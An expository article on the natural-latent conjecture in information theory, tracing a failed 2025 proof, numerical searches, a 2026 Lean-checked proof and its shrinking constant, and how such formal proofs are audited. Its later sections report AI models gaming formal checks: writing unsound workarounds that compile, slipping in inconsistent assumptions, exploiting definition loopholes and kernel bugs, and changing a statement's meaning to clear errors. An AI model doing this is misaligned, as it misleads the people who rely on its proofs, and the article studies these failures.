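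Gillen and Harwood therefore switched to sympy, a symbolic mathematics library that can calculate to any chosen precision, and the counterexample still held. Sympy turned out to have a bug of its own, occasionally dropping precision without warning, which gave them some wrong KL values, and they later moved to Mathematica. By then, the counterexample had led them to a specific faulty step that anyone could check by hand.

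The ratios also depended on how people combined the errors. One example that included the mediation error had a ratio of more than 9.77 when the denominator was the largest error, and 3.39 when it was the sum. Stronger examples soon made this choice unimportant. One of the authors took a limit of Gillen and Harwood's construction and found that even the ratio to the sum could be made arbitrarily large.

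In the thread, the authors first reported that they were checking the code, and soon said they were more than 80 per cent sure the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They tried other definitions of error and proposed a general rule for chaining approximations together, which Lorell then refuted numerically for arbitrary diagrams.

A narrower version is true, and they proved it with help from a language model. If a distribution is forced to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is at most the sum of the two separate errors. This bound holds in the three-outcome example, where the divergence is only 2t. But the conjecture concerns the errors of the resampled latent, which are averages over the resampled distribution. The combination X = 0, Y = 1, L = 1 never occurs in the original distribution,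 so a bound averaged over that distribution gives it no weight, but after resampling it has probability t/2.

### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025 Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, published a version of the lemma that does hold. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

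JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

P is never more than twice M, so the logarithm of P/M is at most log 2 for every outcome. The square root of this divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so the path argument works directly, without shrinking anything or expanding it in a Taylor series.

Let a and b be the errors of the two redundancy conditions before resampling, and m the mediation error. Resampling reduces the first redundancy error to zero. The second is then at most (2√a + √b)², and the mediation error is at most (2√a + √m)². Each of the new errors is at most 5(a + b + m). If a, b and m all equal ε, the two sharper bounds both equal 9ε, and 9 is the factor in the failed lemma.

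In the three-outcome example with tiny t, the larger redundancy error measured this way is about 0.62t bits before resampling and 0.56t after it, so the error no longer explodes. Lorell also tested the bounds on systems of three binary variables, by random sampling and by using an optimiser to search for violations, and the bounds held in every check.

However, the rest of the theory uses KL divergence and entropy. A small Jensen–Shannon error doesn't imply a small KL error, as the same example shows, so this lemma can't simply replace the old one in the August proof. Lorell wrote that he was not sure whether to switch everything to Jensen–Shannon divergence. A commenter thought KL divergence was the more principled choice for natural latents because it measures how much worse prediction or compression gets with the wrong distribution, which gives minds a reason to prefer some models to others.

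### Searching for a counterexample to the conjecture

After the proof failed, nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. Harwood and Gillen kept working on it, and in January 2026 they reported a good deal of numerical evidence for it but no proof.

They started with a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y, which are available for any X and Y. Each has only one error, which is I(X;Y) for the constant, H(X|Y) for the copy of X, and H(Y|X) for the copy of Y. The best deterministic error is therefore at most the smallest of these three. More generally, Harwood noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any function of X and Y together has redundancy errors of at most H(X|Y) and H(Y|X), because once Y is known, the function depends only on X, and vice versa.

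The search fixes a distribution for X and Y, then uses a numerical optimiser to look for the latent with the smallest sum of stochastic errors and the latent with the smallest sum of deterministic errors. The ratio of the two sums is a lower bound on C, provided the optimiser has found the true minimum in the deterministic case.

Harwood and Gillen studied one case most closely, in which X, Y and L are all binary and X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single number δ then determines the joint distribution of X and Y. Each of the two outcomes where X and Y agree has probability ¼ + δ, and each of the two where they differ has probability ¼ − δ. For δ between 0 and 1/8, the best stochastic latent is a constant, so the ratio is 1. Above 1/8, adding noise improves the latent, and the ratio rises to a peak of 1.818 at δ = 0.195.

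The peak falls at that δ because X and Y then disagree 11 per cent of the time, which makes I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) equal, at half a bit each. The constant and the copy therefore both have a total error of 0.5 bits, and no deterministic latent does better. A stochastic latent has a lower error if it equals the common value of X and Y about 95 per cent of the time when they agree, and is a fair coin flip when they don't. Its mediation error is then about 0.07 bits and each redundancy error about 0.10. The total is 0.275 bits, so the ratio of deterministic to stochastic error is 0.5/0.275, or about 1.82.

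They came close to a proof for this special case. They found a formula for the best stochastic latent, involving a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, and showed that no small change improves it. They did not rule out a better latent elsewhere. Giving the values of X and Y unequal probabilities changed the curves but did not produce a worse ratio.

The binary results suggest a way to prove the conjecture in general. In the graph, the best deterministic error exactly matches the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). If every stochastic latent had error at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, either the constant or one of the two copies would always be good enough.

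A reader's example in the comments, the pair of strings that share only their first k bits, rules this out. The best stochastic error is zero, but I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits. The simple latents therefore have large errors, even though a perfect deterministic latent exists. Binary variables can't show this problem, because two values are too few to encode both a shared part and a private part. Three values are enough, for example with 1 and 2 in one block and 3 in another.

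Harwood and Gillen also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The convexity of KL divergence relates the mixture's redundancy errors to those of its parts, but it gives an upper bound on the stochastic error, and the conjecture needs a lower bound. Reversed versions of the inequality gave bounds of the form stochastic error ≥ k × deterministic error − c, with c > 0, which are uninformative when the errors are small.

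### What a search can miss

A single distribution can refute a claim about all distributions, as one did for the lemma, and checking it may take only a few lines of arithmetic. Refuting the conjecture would take more work, because it requires showing that every deterministic latent for some X and Y is bad, not just the ones an optimiser tried. No number of failed searches for a counterexample can prove the conjecture, because there are infinitely many distributions and each variable can have any number of values.

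The searches also become less reliable as the variables take more values. For observables with three values each, Harwood and Gillen ran one optimiser over distributions of X and Y, with another inside it to find the best latents. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, except for a few higher ones where the inner optimiser had got stuck. Someone will probably investigate a ratio that looks too high because the optimiser got stuck on the deterministic side, but getting stuck on the stochastic side makes the ratio look too low and could hide a real counterexample.

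There is direct evidence that this search fell short. A variable with three values can give one of them zero probability, or nearly zero, and then it behaves like a binary variable. The worst ratio for three values must therefore be at least the binary figure of 1.82, but the search reached only 1.79. In August 2026, after Lorell's Lean proof had established that C is finite, another Lean proof showed that C is at least 1.948.

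Harwood and Gillen called their results "moderately strong evidence" for the conjecture, which seems fair. They had searched for tens of hours, tried many distributions by hand, and knew that the conjecture held in the exact case. But Wentworth and Lorell's plots had also supported the resampling lemma, which failed at probabilities that an ordinary search would almost never reach.

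## The Lean proof of August 2026 and the search for the best constant

On 11 August 2026 David Lorell announced that the conjecture is true. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write a new proof in Lean rather than repairing the old argument, and Lean accepted the new proof. The post that contained the failed proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now opens with a link to the new one.

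The theorem says that there is a number C such that, for any observables X and Y with finitely many values, some function G of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

for every latent V. The left side is the total deterministic error of G, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of V. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771.

G may depend on both observables together, and the two entropies on the left measure how uncertain G remains when only one of them is known. So if a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too, with a total error at most C times as large.

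### One number for every distribution

The order of the quantifiers matters a great deal. C comes first, so a single number has to work for every joint distribution of X and Y. If C could depend on the distribution, the theorem would say almost nothing. For one fixed distribution, the best total stochastic error is either zero or positive. If it is zero, the block label is a perfect G. If it is positive, we can take any G at all, divide its error by the best stochastic error, and call the result C. (This argument requires some latent to attain the best stochastic error, not merely approach it, and Lorell's Lean files include a proof that one does.)

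A constant that depended on the number of values would not be much better. A patch of 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible values. Even a constant that grew only as the logarithm of that number would be in the hundreds, and it would grow with every added pixel. With a universal constant, an analyst who finds a good stochastic latent in some data can conclude that a deterministic one exists without knowing anything else about the distribution.

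G comes before V in the statement, so the same G has to work for every V. This is no stronger than letting G depend on V. Choosing G amounts to partitioning the possible pairs of values into groups. There are only finitely many ways to do that, so there is a partition with the lowest total error, and it is the right choice whatever V is.

V can contain any amount of noise. For example, it could be the block label with ten coin flips attached. V therefore can't serve as G in general, so the proof has to show that a different latent exists.

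The new proof doesn't give a practical way to find that latent. Two binary observables have four possible pairs and 15 partitions, which is few enough to check them all. With three values each there are 21,147 partitions, and with four values each about 10 billion. The failed proof was more helpful here. One author pointed out in the comments on that post that a program could start from the resampled latent and keep improving it until it reached an optimum. Lorell would like a constructive version of the new proof.

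### From 1771 to 96

Lorell did not try to explain where 1771 comes from, and expected to replace it soon. A reader of the announcement used Anthropic's model Fable to lower the constant to 698, again with a proof in Lean. Part of that argument uses maximal correlation, the largest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. A later contribution to Lorell's Lean repository lowered the constant to 96, and the commenter who announced this was optimistic that it would soon reach single digits.

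The factor of 9 in the failed proof can't be compared directly with 1771, because it applied to the largest of the three errors and the new factor applies to their sum. Suppose that V has an error of ε on each condition. The failed proof, had it been valid, would have given a latent with errors of 0, 9ε and 9ε, or 18ε in total. The new theorem bounds the total by 3Cε, which is 5313ε for C = 1771 and 288ε for C = 96. C would have to fall to 6 to bring that bound down to 18ε.

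The theorem's usefulness to an analyst depends on the size of the constant C. A yes-or-no concept carries at most 1 bit. If X and Y share only that bit, a constant latent already has a total error of at most 1 bit, because its only nonzero error is I(X;Y). The theorem's bound, C times the sum of the stochastic errors, improves on this 1-bit bound only when those errors sum to less than 1/C bits.

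The table converts this threshold into the slip rate from the block example, where Y sometimes comes from the wrong block. A label with that slip rate has a total stochastic error equal to the threshold. The last two rows use smaller constants that nobody has yet proved.

| C | Largest useful total stochastic error, in bits | Equivalent slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 0.0006 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 698 | 0.0014 | 1 in 10,000 |
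| 96 | 0.010 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 7 (not proved) | 0.14 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 (not proved) | 0.5 | 1 in 9 |

With a constant of 1771, the guarantee was empty for nearly any yes-or-no concept one might measure. Estimating an error of 0.0006 bits would mean detecting events that happen a few times in 100,000 samples. With a constant of 96, an analyst would need about 3,300 samples with no slips to be 95 per cent confident that a concept is within the threshold. With a constant of 7, about 150 would be enough. The threshold is higher for richer concepts because it grows in proportion to the number of bits that X and Y share.

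The same arithmetic carries over to translation between agents. Suppose that Alice's latent V has stochastic errors that sum to ε. Combining the new theorem with Mediator Determines Redund, which Wentworth and Lorell had already proved, gives, for any latent B in Bob's model,

H(G|B) ≤ I(X;Y|B) + Cε.

If B is an exact mediator and ε is 0.001 bits, C = 96 gives 0.096 bits, so someone who knows B can guess G with at most a 4.8 per cent chance of error. C = 1771 gives 1.77 bits, which is no guarantee for a yes-or-no concept. When C = 96, G's mediation error is also at most 0.096 bits, so if X and Y share 1 bit, G must carry at least 0.9 bits and can't be trivial. But Alice gets this guarantee only for G, which may be coarser than the concept she started with.

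Lorell also wanted a small constant because a proof that came close to the best possible value would be more likely to show how stochastic and deterministic latents are related. If the best possible C is about 2, a proof that gives only 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

### How small the constant can be

A single distribution gives a lower bound on C if every G is worse than a particular V by some factor. The binary case studied by Harwood and Gillen is one such distribution, with a ratio of 1.82. The constant and the two copies tie there at 0.5 bits, and a check by hand confirms that none of the other 12 partitions does better. The closest, at 0.509 bits, is a label that singles out one of the two outcomes where X and Y agree.

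Harwood and Gillen had not quite proved that their stochastic latent was the best possible. That gap matters for an upper bound in the binary case, but not here, since a better one would only increase the ratio.

Some algebra shows what the ratio measures. Written out in entropies, the total stochastic error of V is

H(X|Y) + H(Y|X) + 2H(X|V) + 2H(Y|V) − 3H(X,Y|V).

The first two terms don't depend on V. The rest is an average over V's values and depends only on how V divides up the distribution. Choosing V therefore means splitting each outcome's probability among V's values. G also divides up the distribution, but because it is a function, it must assign each outcome's whole probability to a single value. The stochastic and deterministic errors are equal for a function of X and Y, so the same formula covers both. C is the largest factor by which this restriction can increase the error.

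Adding noise to a latent doesn't always reduce its error. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the latent is a copy of X or a constant, and the latent includes the result of the toss. Its total error is then the average of the copy's error and the constant's error, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The noisy latent in the binary example does better because it doesn't include the results of its coin tosses. When X and Y disagree, it is 0 or 1 at random, and its value doesn't reveal that a coin toss decided it.

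In August, Lorell thought the true constant C was probably about 1.838, which "kept showing up everywhere" in testing and was close to Harwood and Gillen's figure. A reader doubted it, and a GitHub user called satchlj then published a Lean proof that C is at least 1.948.

So the numerical searches had suggested too low a value. They dealt mostly with observables that have two or three values, and observables with more values could behave differently. In one example, X is spread evenly over a very long range, and Y is X plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. (A fine enough grid makes both finite without changing the numbers much.) V is the midpoint of X and Y plus independent normal noise with a variance of ¾. Given V, the correlation between X and Y is ½, so the mediation error is ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.208 bits. Each redundancy error is exactly the same, so the total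 is 0.623 bits.

One choice of G is to divide the range into equal bins and record which bin contains X. If the bins are narrow, Y often falls in a neighbouring bin and gives the wrong answer. If they are wide, the bin leaves out much of what X and Y share. The best width is about 3.6, where H(G|Y) is 0.723 bits and I(X;Y|G) is 0.524, for a total of 1.247, or 2.002 times the stochastic error. An ordinary case of measurement noise therefore gives a higher ratio than any found in the binary searches. This doesn't prove that C exceeds 2, because some partition other than equal bins might give a slightly lower total.

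C has been proved to lie between 1.948 and 96, bounds that differ by a factor of about 49. Even finding its exact value would not let an analyst treat stochastic and deterministic errors as interchangeable, because in the worst case, replacing a stochastic latent with the best deterministic one multiplies the total error by at least 1.948.

### A stronger version that fails

The theorem bounds a sum of errors, so G can do worse than V on one condition and make up for it on another. One reader objected that mediation matters most in many applications, so a theorem that kept the mediation error from growing would be more useful. Such a theorem would guarantee, for every V, a G whose mediation error is no larger than V's and whose total redundancy error is at most some constant times V's.

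That version is false. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5 that is simple enough to check by hand. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped with probability 0.1. Let V equal X with probability 0.1 and be blank otherwise. Then H(X|Y) = 0.469 bits and I(X;Y) = 0.531 bits.

V's mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits, because X and Y keep all their dependence whenever V is blank. Its redundancy errors are I(V;X|Y) = 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 and I(V;Y|X) = 0.

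G must have a mediation error of at most 0.478 bits, which narrowly rules out a constant, whose error is 0.531. Every other function of X and Y has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469. This is because the four outcomes form a square, with X giving the row and Y the column. Any partition into more than one group separates at least two pairs of neighbouring outcomes, and each separated pair adds half of 0.469. A copy of X achieves this minimum and has no mediation error, so it is the best choice available, and its redundancy error is exactly ten times V's.

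The factor can exceed ten. If V reveals X with probability 0.001, the factor is 1000, because a constant still narrowly misses the cut-off and the copy of X has the same error as before.

| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, which reveals X 10% of the time | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

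This example is consistent with the summed theorem. The copy of X has a lower total error than V, so the bound holds for V even with C = 1. V records its own coin toss, and latents that do this can't have a lower total error than every function. They can do better than functions under a fixed limit on mediation error, because they can have any mediation error between those of the constant and the copy, while a function can only have one or the other.

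The failure depends on the limit being exact. If the theorem allowed G up to twice V's mediation error, a constant G, which has no redundancy error, would qualify whenever V revealed X no more than half the time. When V reveals X more often than that, the copy of X has less than twice V's error. This family of examples therefore can't refute a version with a little slack in the mediation condition, and the reader who proposed the original version is now examining a weakened form. The theorem might also be strengthened by giving mediation a different weight in the sum. The proved theorem already covers any fixed weight, but its constant factor gets worse as the weight moves away from 1. For example, counting the mediation error ten times could multiply the factor by ten. Whether one factor works for all weights is a separate question.

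The two versions are worded almost identically, since in both a good noisy latent implies a good noiseless one. Someone who remembered only that much might wrongly use the theorem to remove the noise while keeping mediation at its current level.

### More than two observables

Real applications usually involve many observables, such as a thousand rolls of a die or the patches of a photograph. The reader who had wanted to fix the mediation error also set out to extend the theorem to any number of observables. Claude Opus 5 had advised caution because the proof of the 698 bound relied on tools made for exactly two variables. But GPT 5.6 did most of the work on a Lean proof for any finite number of observables, which satchlj published. The constant in that proof depends on the number of observables.

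With more than two observables, redundancy can mean several things. A strong natural latent can be determined from any single observable, while a weak one can be determined from all the observables but one, whichever one is left out. These conditions are the same for two observables but very different for a thousand rolls of a biased die. Any 999 rolls give a good estimate of the bias, while one roll gives almost no information about it. The bias, suitably rounded, is therefore a reasonable weak natural latent and a very poor strong one.

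The first version of the many-observable proof covered only weak natural latents, although its author had meant to prove the strong case. A later version covers both, along with every intermediate case in which a given number of observables is missing.

Because the constant depends on the number of observables, an analyst with a thousand die rolls may again do better to group them into two batches and apply the theorem for two observables. The theorem allows observables with any finite number of values, so the bound of 96 holds however long the batches are. The conclusion is weaker, though, since each batch determines the resulting latent but individual rolls may not.

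## What a passing check does and does not guarantee

Lean has accepted Lorell's theorem, the smaller constants and the extension to many observables. Anyone who uses these results still relies on several things besides the proofs. Software can check some of them, and a reader has to judge the rest.

| What the user relies on | What software can check | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | Separately written kernels can check the same proof | Whether the version in use has known bugs |
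| The axioms | Lean can list every axiom the theorem depends on | Whether any axiom beyond the standard three is acceptable |
| No unproved steps | A missing step shows up in the list of axioms | Nothing |
| Library definitions | Whether they are well formed | How they behave in edge cases |
| New definitions | Whether they are well formed | Whether they define the intended quantities |
| The formal statement | Some kinds of empty statement | Whether it expresses the intended claim |

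### Axioms, placeholders and the stricter tool

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Nearly all formal mathematics in Lean uses the same three, which Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) explains in plain terms. The axiom propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets an author treat different descriptions of one object as equal, such as the pairs (3,1) and (4,2) when both stand for the integer 2. Classical.choice supplies an element of any nonempty collection without specifying which, so a proof can show that something exists without producing it. Someone who accepts ordinary mathematics has no reason to object to any of these.

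An author who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place. Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, but according to Lean's manual, the ticks appear even if an earlier lemma still contains a "sorry". The list of axioms a proof depends on reveals the gap, because Lean treats every missing step as an extra axiom. The list also shows whether the proof relies on running compiled code, which can be 10,000 times faster than calculating inside the kernel but requires the user to trust the whole compiler too.

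How much more checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. They belong there even without any intent to deceive because, as Freer and Subramanian point out, a language model will find workarounds that compile even when they are unsound.

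The manual recommends the tool comparator for such proofs. The user writes the theorem statement in their own file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved theorem is the one in the user's file. A submission therefore can't change the statement's meaning unnoticed. The user still relies on the kernel, the sandbox, comparator and their own statement.

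### Kernel bugs found in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people found several soundness bugs in Lean, meaning bugs that let someone prove a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator.

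The bug that the developers fixed six days later was worse. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with finding it and warns that an exploit could get past comparator too. Nanoda, an independent kernel, did not have this bug. But the developers' *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false proof about the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, which had a second, unrelated bug. Two checkers that share no code protect well against accidents, but less well against a proof written to exploit a flaw in each.

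The release of 14 September fixed three more problems. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find them, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Nanoda also accepted one of the resulting false proofs, though the developers believe another checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug.

Lorell announced the natural-latent proof on 11 August, so the version of Lean that first checked it probably still had the three bugs that the September release fixed. This is only a small reason for doubt, because all three bugs need deliberately constructed input, which an ordinary argument about entropies doesn't require. Anyone who is worried can run the proof through a repaired kernel, which takes computer time but no further mathematics. A mistake in the theorem statement is more likely, and a repaired kernel would not detect it.

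### Definitions and statements

The simplest way for a statement to go wrong is for its hypotheses to contradict each other. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example "any prime number equal to 4 is odd." Lean accepts this theorem because no prime equals 4 and anything follows from a contradiction. Such a theorem is called vacuous, and it can look sensible when its subject is less familiar than primes.

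Library definitions cause subtler trouble. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives both x/0 and log 0 the value 0. Suppose someone defines Kullback–Leibler divergence by typing in the textbook formula. Let P give probability ½ to each of two outcomes, and let Q give all its probability to the first. The true divergence is infinite, because P allows something that Q rules out. Lean's conventions give

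½ log₂(½ / 1) + ½ log₂(½ / 0) = −½ + 0 = −½ bit.

A negative divergence would invalidate any general theorem about chains of approximations, such as Wentworth and Lorell's Factorization Transfer. A formula that can produce one is still safe for mutual information, where the second distribution is the product of the first's marginals. If P(x)P(y) is zero, then P(x,y) is zero too, and the term correctly drops out. A reader of the natural-latent files needs to know both facts to judge where such a formula is safe.

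New definitions need the same care, because small changes can make a hard theorem trivial. Lorell's theorem compares the best function G with every latent V, including noisy ones. If a formal statement allowed only V that are functions of X and Y, the theorem would hold with C = 1, since a function's stochastic and deterministic errors are equal and G could be the best such V. Lean would accept a short proof of this version. Changing the logarithm's base, however, makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides by the same number.

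Some of this reading can be automated. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test for vacuity that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, and the most likely reason is that the hypotheses contradict each other. A formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted the test. A model had translated the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the translation had been judged faithful, but two of the hypotheses could not both be true.

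Another check is to give an example that satisfies the hypotheses. This is a serious project in *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a formalization in geometry, because even the standard examples are hard to construct in Lean. It is easy for natural latents, because the two-observable theorem assumes only a joint distribution of two variables with finitely many values, such as two fair coins. The block example is a good further test, because the formal definitions should give the block label zero error and a constant a mediation error of 1 bit.

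### How readers checked the natural-latent proof

Lorell relied on Lean to check the proof, but the statement had to be checked by reading it. In the discussion below the announcement, Lorell admitted to not having read the proof's internals very carefully and called this "both a cost and selling point" of using Lean. Another reader examined the top-level statement and the custom definitions behind it and thought they looked right.

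One reader had a team of Sol and Opus models look for exploits and compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and they found no problem. Someone replied that a model that reads AI-written text may fall into the same way of thinking as the model that wrote it. Two models can also share a misunderstanding because they learned from similar data. Their approval is therefore useful, particularly as an easy way to check for obvious tricks, but it is much weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

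The best evidence came from a reader who had formalized the same conjecture without AI before Lorell's post appeared. This reader wrote a little code to derive their own statement from Lorell's theorem, then ran the result through comparator. Anyone who trusts the reader's statement therefore doesn't have to trust Lorell's definitions or anything an AI wrote. Lorell's theorem is now a lemma in the proof of that statement, and if it had been vacuous or too weak, the derivation should have failed.

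The remaining risk is that the reader's own statement is too weak. Suppose that each author had a 5 per cent chance of misstating the conjecture. If their mistakes were independent, both would misstate it only once in 400 attempts, and even then one statement usually wouldn't imply the other. The mistakes aren't fully independent, because both authors worked from the same informal description, and a flaw in it would affect both statements. A mistake in translating the description into Lean, such as a missing condition or a misplaced quantifier, would probably affect only one.

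Matching statements are no help if a submitted file changes how Lean interprets them. Comparator is built to prevent that, but it doesn't rule out the kind of kernel bug that the developers fixed on 28 July.

Claude Opus 5 later checked the proof that lowered the constant to 698. It reported that it had rebuilt the project from a clean copy, completed all 8,734 build jobs, and confirmed that no step was missing. The theorem depended on exactly the three standard axioms, which shows that the proof didn't rely on a large calculation in compiled code, as a proof that arrives at a number like 698 easily could have.

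These checks apply to particular theorems. The independent formalization supports the original result for two observables, with C = 1771. If a proof lowers the constant but keeps the same definitions, only one number in the statement changes, so a reader has little more to check. The theorem for many observables uses new definitions, so it needs its own audit.

### Two statements that did not match

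The many-observable theorem also had the more serious mismatch. Its author wrote in the discussion that they had looked at the formal statement and definitions and were happy with them. In the same comment, they said they were somewhat embarrassed to notice that the proof covered only weak natural latents (determined by all the observables but one), not the strong ones (determined by any single observable) they had intended.

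The two conditions are easy to confuse because research on natural latents has used both. *calculating natural latents via resampling* uses the any-one version and describes it as stronger than the condition in earlier posts. The conditions are the same with two observables, so no test on the original theorem could have distinguished them.

A latent can satisfy the weak redundancy condition but fail the strong one, as an example with three coins shows. The first two coins are fair and independent, and the third is heads if they match and tails otherwise. The latent is the record of all three. Any two coins determine the third, so the weak condition holds exactly. The coins are independent given the record, since nothing about them remains uncertain. But each coin alone leaves 1 bit of the record unknown, so the strong condition fails by 1 bit for each coin. Calculating the formal redundancy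 error in this example would have shown which condition the Lean file contained.

Claude Opus 5 found the other mismatch while rebuilding the 698 proof. The new number appeared in a theorem about an intermediate quantity, while the main theorems that other projects would import still had the constant 1771. Someone who imported them would have got a true result, but a weaker one than the announcement suggested.

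The kernel could not have caught either mistake, because the weak theorem and the theorems with 698 and 1771 were all true and had valid proofs. In each case, people were wrong about what the files contained. The author found one mistake after initially approving the statement, and an AI reviewer found the other, so both human reading and AI review can catch such mistakes.

### How often AI-written statements go wrong

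*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often language models write Lean statements that compile but have the wrong meaning. Eight systems translated 227 statements into Lean, without proving them, from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. A translation passed if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

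To test this criterion, three human reviewers, working blind, scored another system's outputs on a random sample of 59 statements. The criterion's results matched the majority verdict on 54. It rarely passed a wrong statement, but it failed some good ones.

For all eight systems, more statements compiled than passed. The gap was widest for an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search the library and use Lean's error messages to repair its work. Of its 198 statements that compiled, 131 passed. The human reviewers examined the other 67 and judged 54 to be real mistranslations. So at least 27 per cent of the statements that Lean accepted from this agent were mistranslated.

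One of the errors comes from the same default-value convention that produced the negative divergence. The textbook statement was that a nonempty set of invertible matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's version did not require the matrices to be invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity, which makes the Lean statement false even though it compiles.

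A model can often get rid of a Lean error message by changing what the statement means. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 9 failed the faithfulness test. When it could see the error messages and try again, 203 compiled, of which 76 failed. The number that compiled and passed rose from 45 to 127, but the share of compiling statements that failed also rose, from 17 to 37 per cent.

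Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did much better. About 95 per cent of the statements they wrote without tools compiled. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of these, but when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections, they classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to GPT-5.2 marking down correct statements written in unusual ways. These results need some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks, which are public, in training.

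As translators improve, an AI judge's objections also become less likely to be correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good statements and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the statements are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 1 per cent are bad, 8 per cent of its rejections are correct, and a person who checks them will mostly find false alarms.

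Human judgment was also an imperfect standard. In two cases, the AI reviewers, using Lean, found real errors in statements that most of the human reviewers had approved. One statement was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

*Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems, counts several kinds of trivially true statement. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write theorems whose conclusion was just "True", while GPT-5 more often claimed only that something exists. Simple pattern searches can catch both, but are less likely to catch the error that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found in an olympiad problem about periodic words. The formal version required that no number below a certain bound be a period of the word, but did not exclude zero. Every word repeats after a shift of zero, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and a model could prove any conclusion from them.

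AI systems can also add assumptions to make a proof easier, as the reader who wrote the independent formalization had seen. These assumptions are easy to overlook because Lean lets an author declare them well above the theorem that uses them. In December 2025, Jason Rute, a member of the Lean community, described AI-written proofs that looked convincing only because of inconsistent assumptions placed before the theorem, though such cases had been rare until then. A loophole in a definition can also let a task pass without a real proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks this way.

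Asking the same AI to check its work again is a poor remedy. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three incorrectly stated goals that survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. Repeated failure to prove a statement is therefore a reason to suspect the statement, but this helps only when the statement is too strong. A statement that is too weak, as in the many-observable theorem, is easier to prove than the intended one, so nothing in the process draws attention to the mistake.

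None of these error rates applies directly to natural latents. The textbook exercises mostly used definitions that Mathlib already has, whereas the natural-latent projects needed some of their own, which probably makes mistakes more likely. But several people read the main statement closely, and one had written a second version of it. I trust that theorem much more than a typical AI-written statement. I trust the newer theorems somewhat less than the main one, because only their authors and a few AI systems have examined them.

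### A checked proof that nobody has read

A theorem that is correctly stated and proved may still teach very little if nobody understands the proof. Lorell declined to write this proof out in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company". When a reader asked why the problem had no common-sense proof, Lorell had no idea whether some intermediate theory that would make the argument short is missing, or whether the conjecture is unnatural and only an equally unnatural argument can prove it.

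*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* traces this complaint to the first computer-assisted proofs, which moved trust from human readers to machines, and to a 1979 debate about the social process by which mathematicians accept a proof. The complaint is especially strong here because the proof doesn't explain how noisy and noiseless latents are related or give a practical way to find the noiseless ones.

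But the guarantee does settle whether the conjecture is true. The proof of August 2025 failed to do so, even though its readers could follow every step. Researchers can stop looking for a counterexample and use the theorem in further proofs, whether or not they understand why it holds. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) adds that the effort saved on checking lines can go into judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. Most of that work remains to be done for Lorell's proof.

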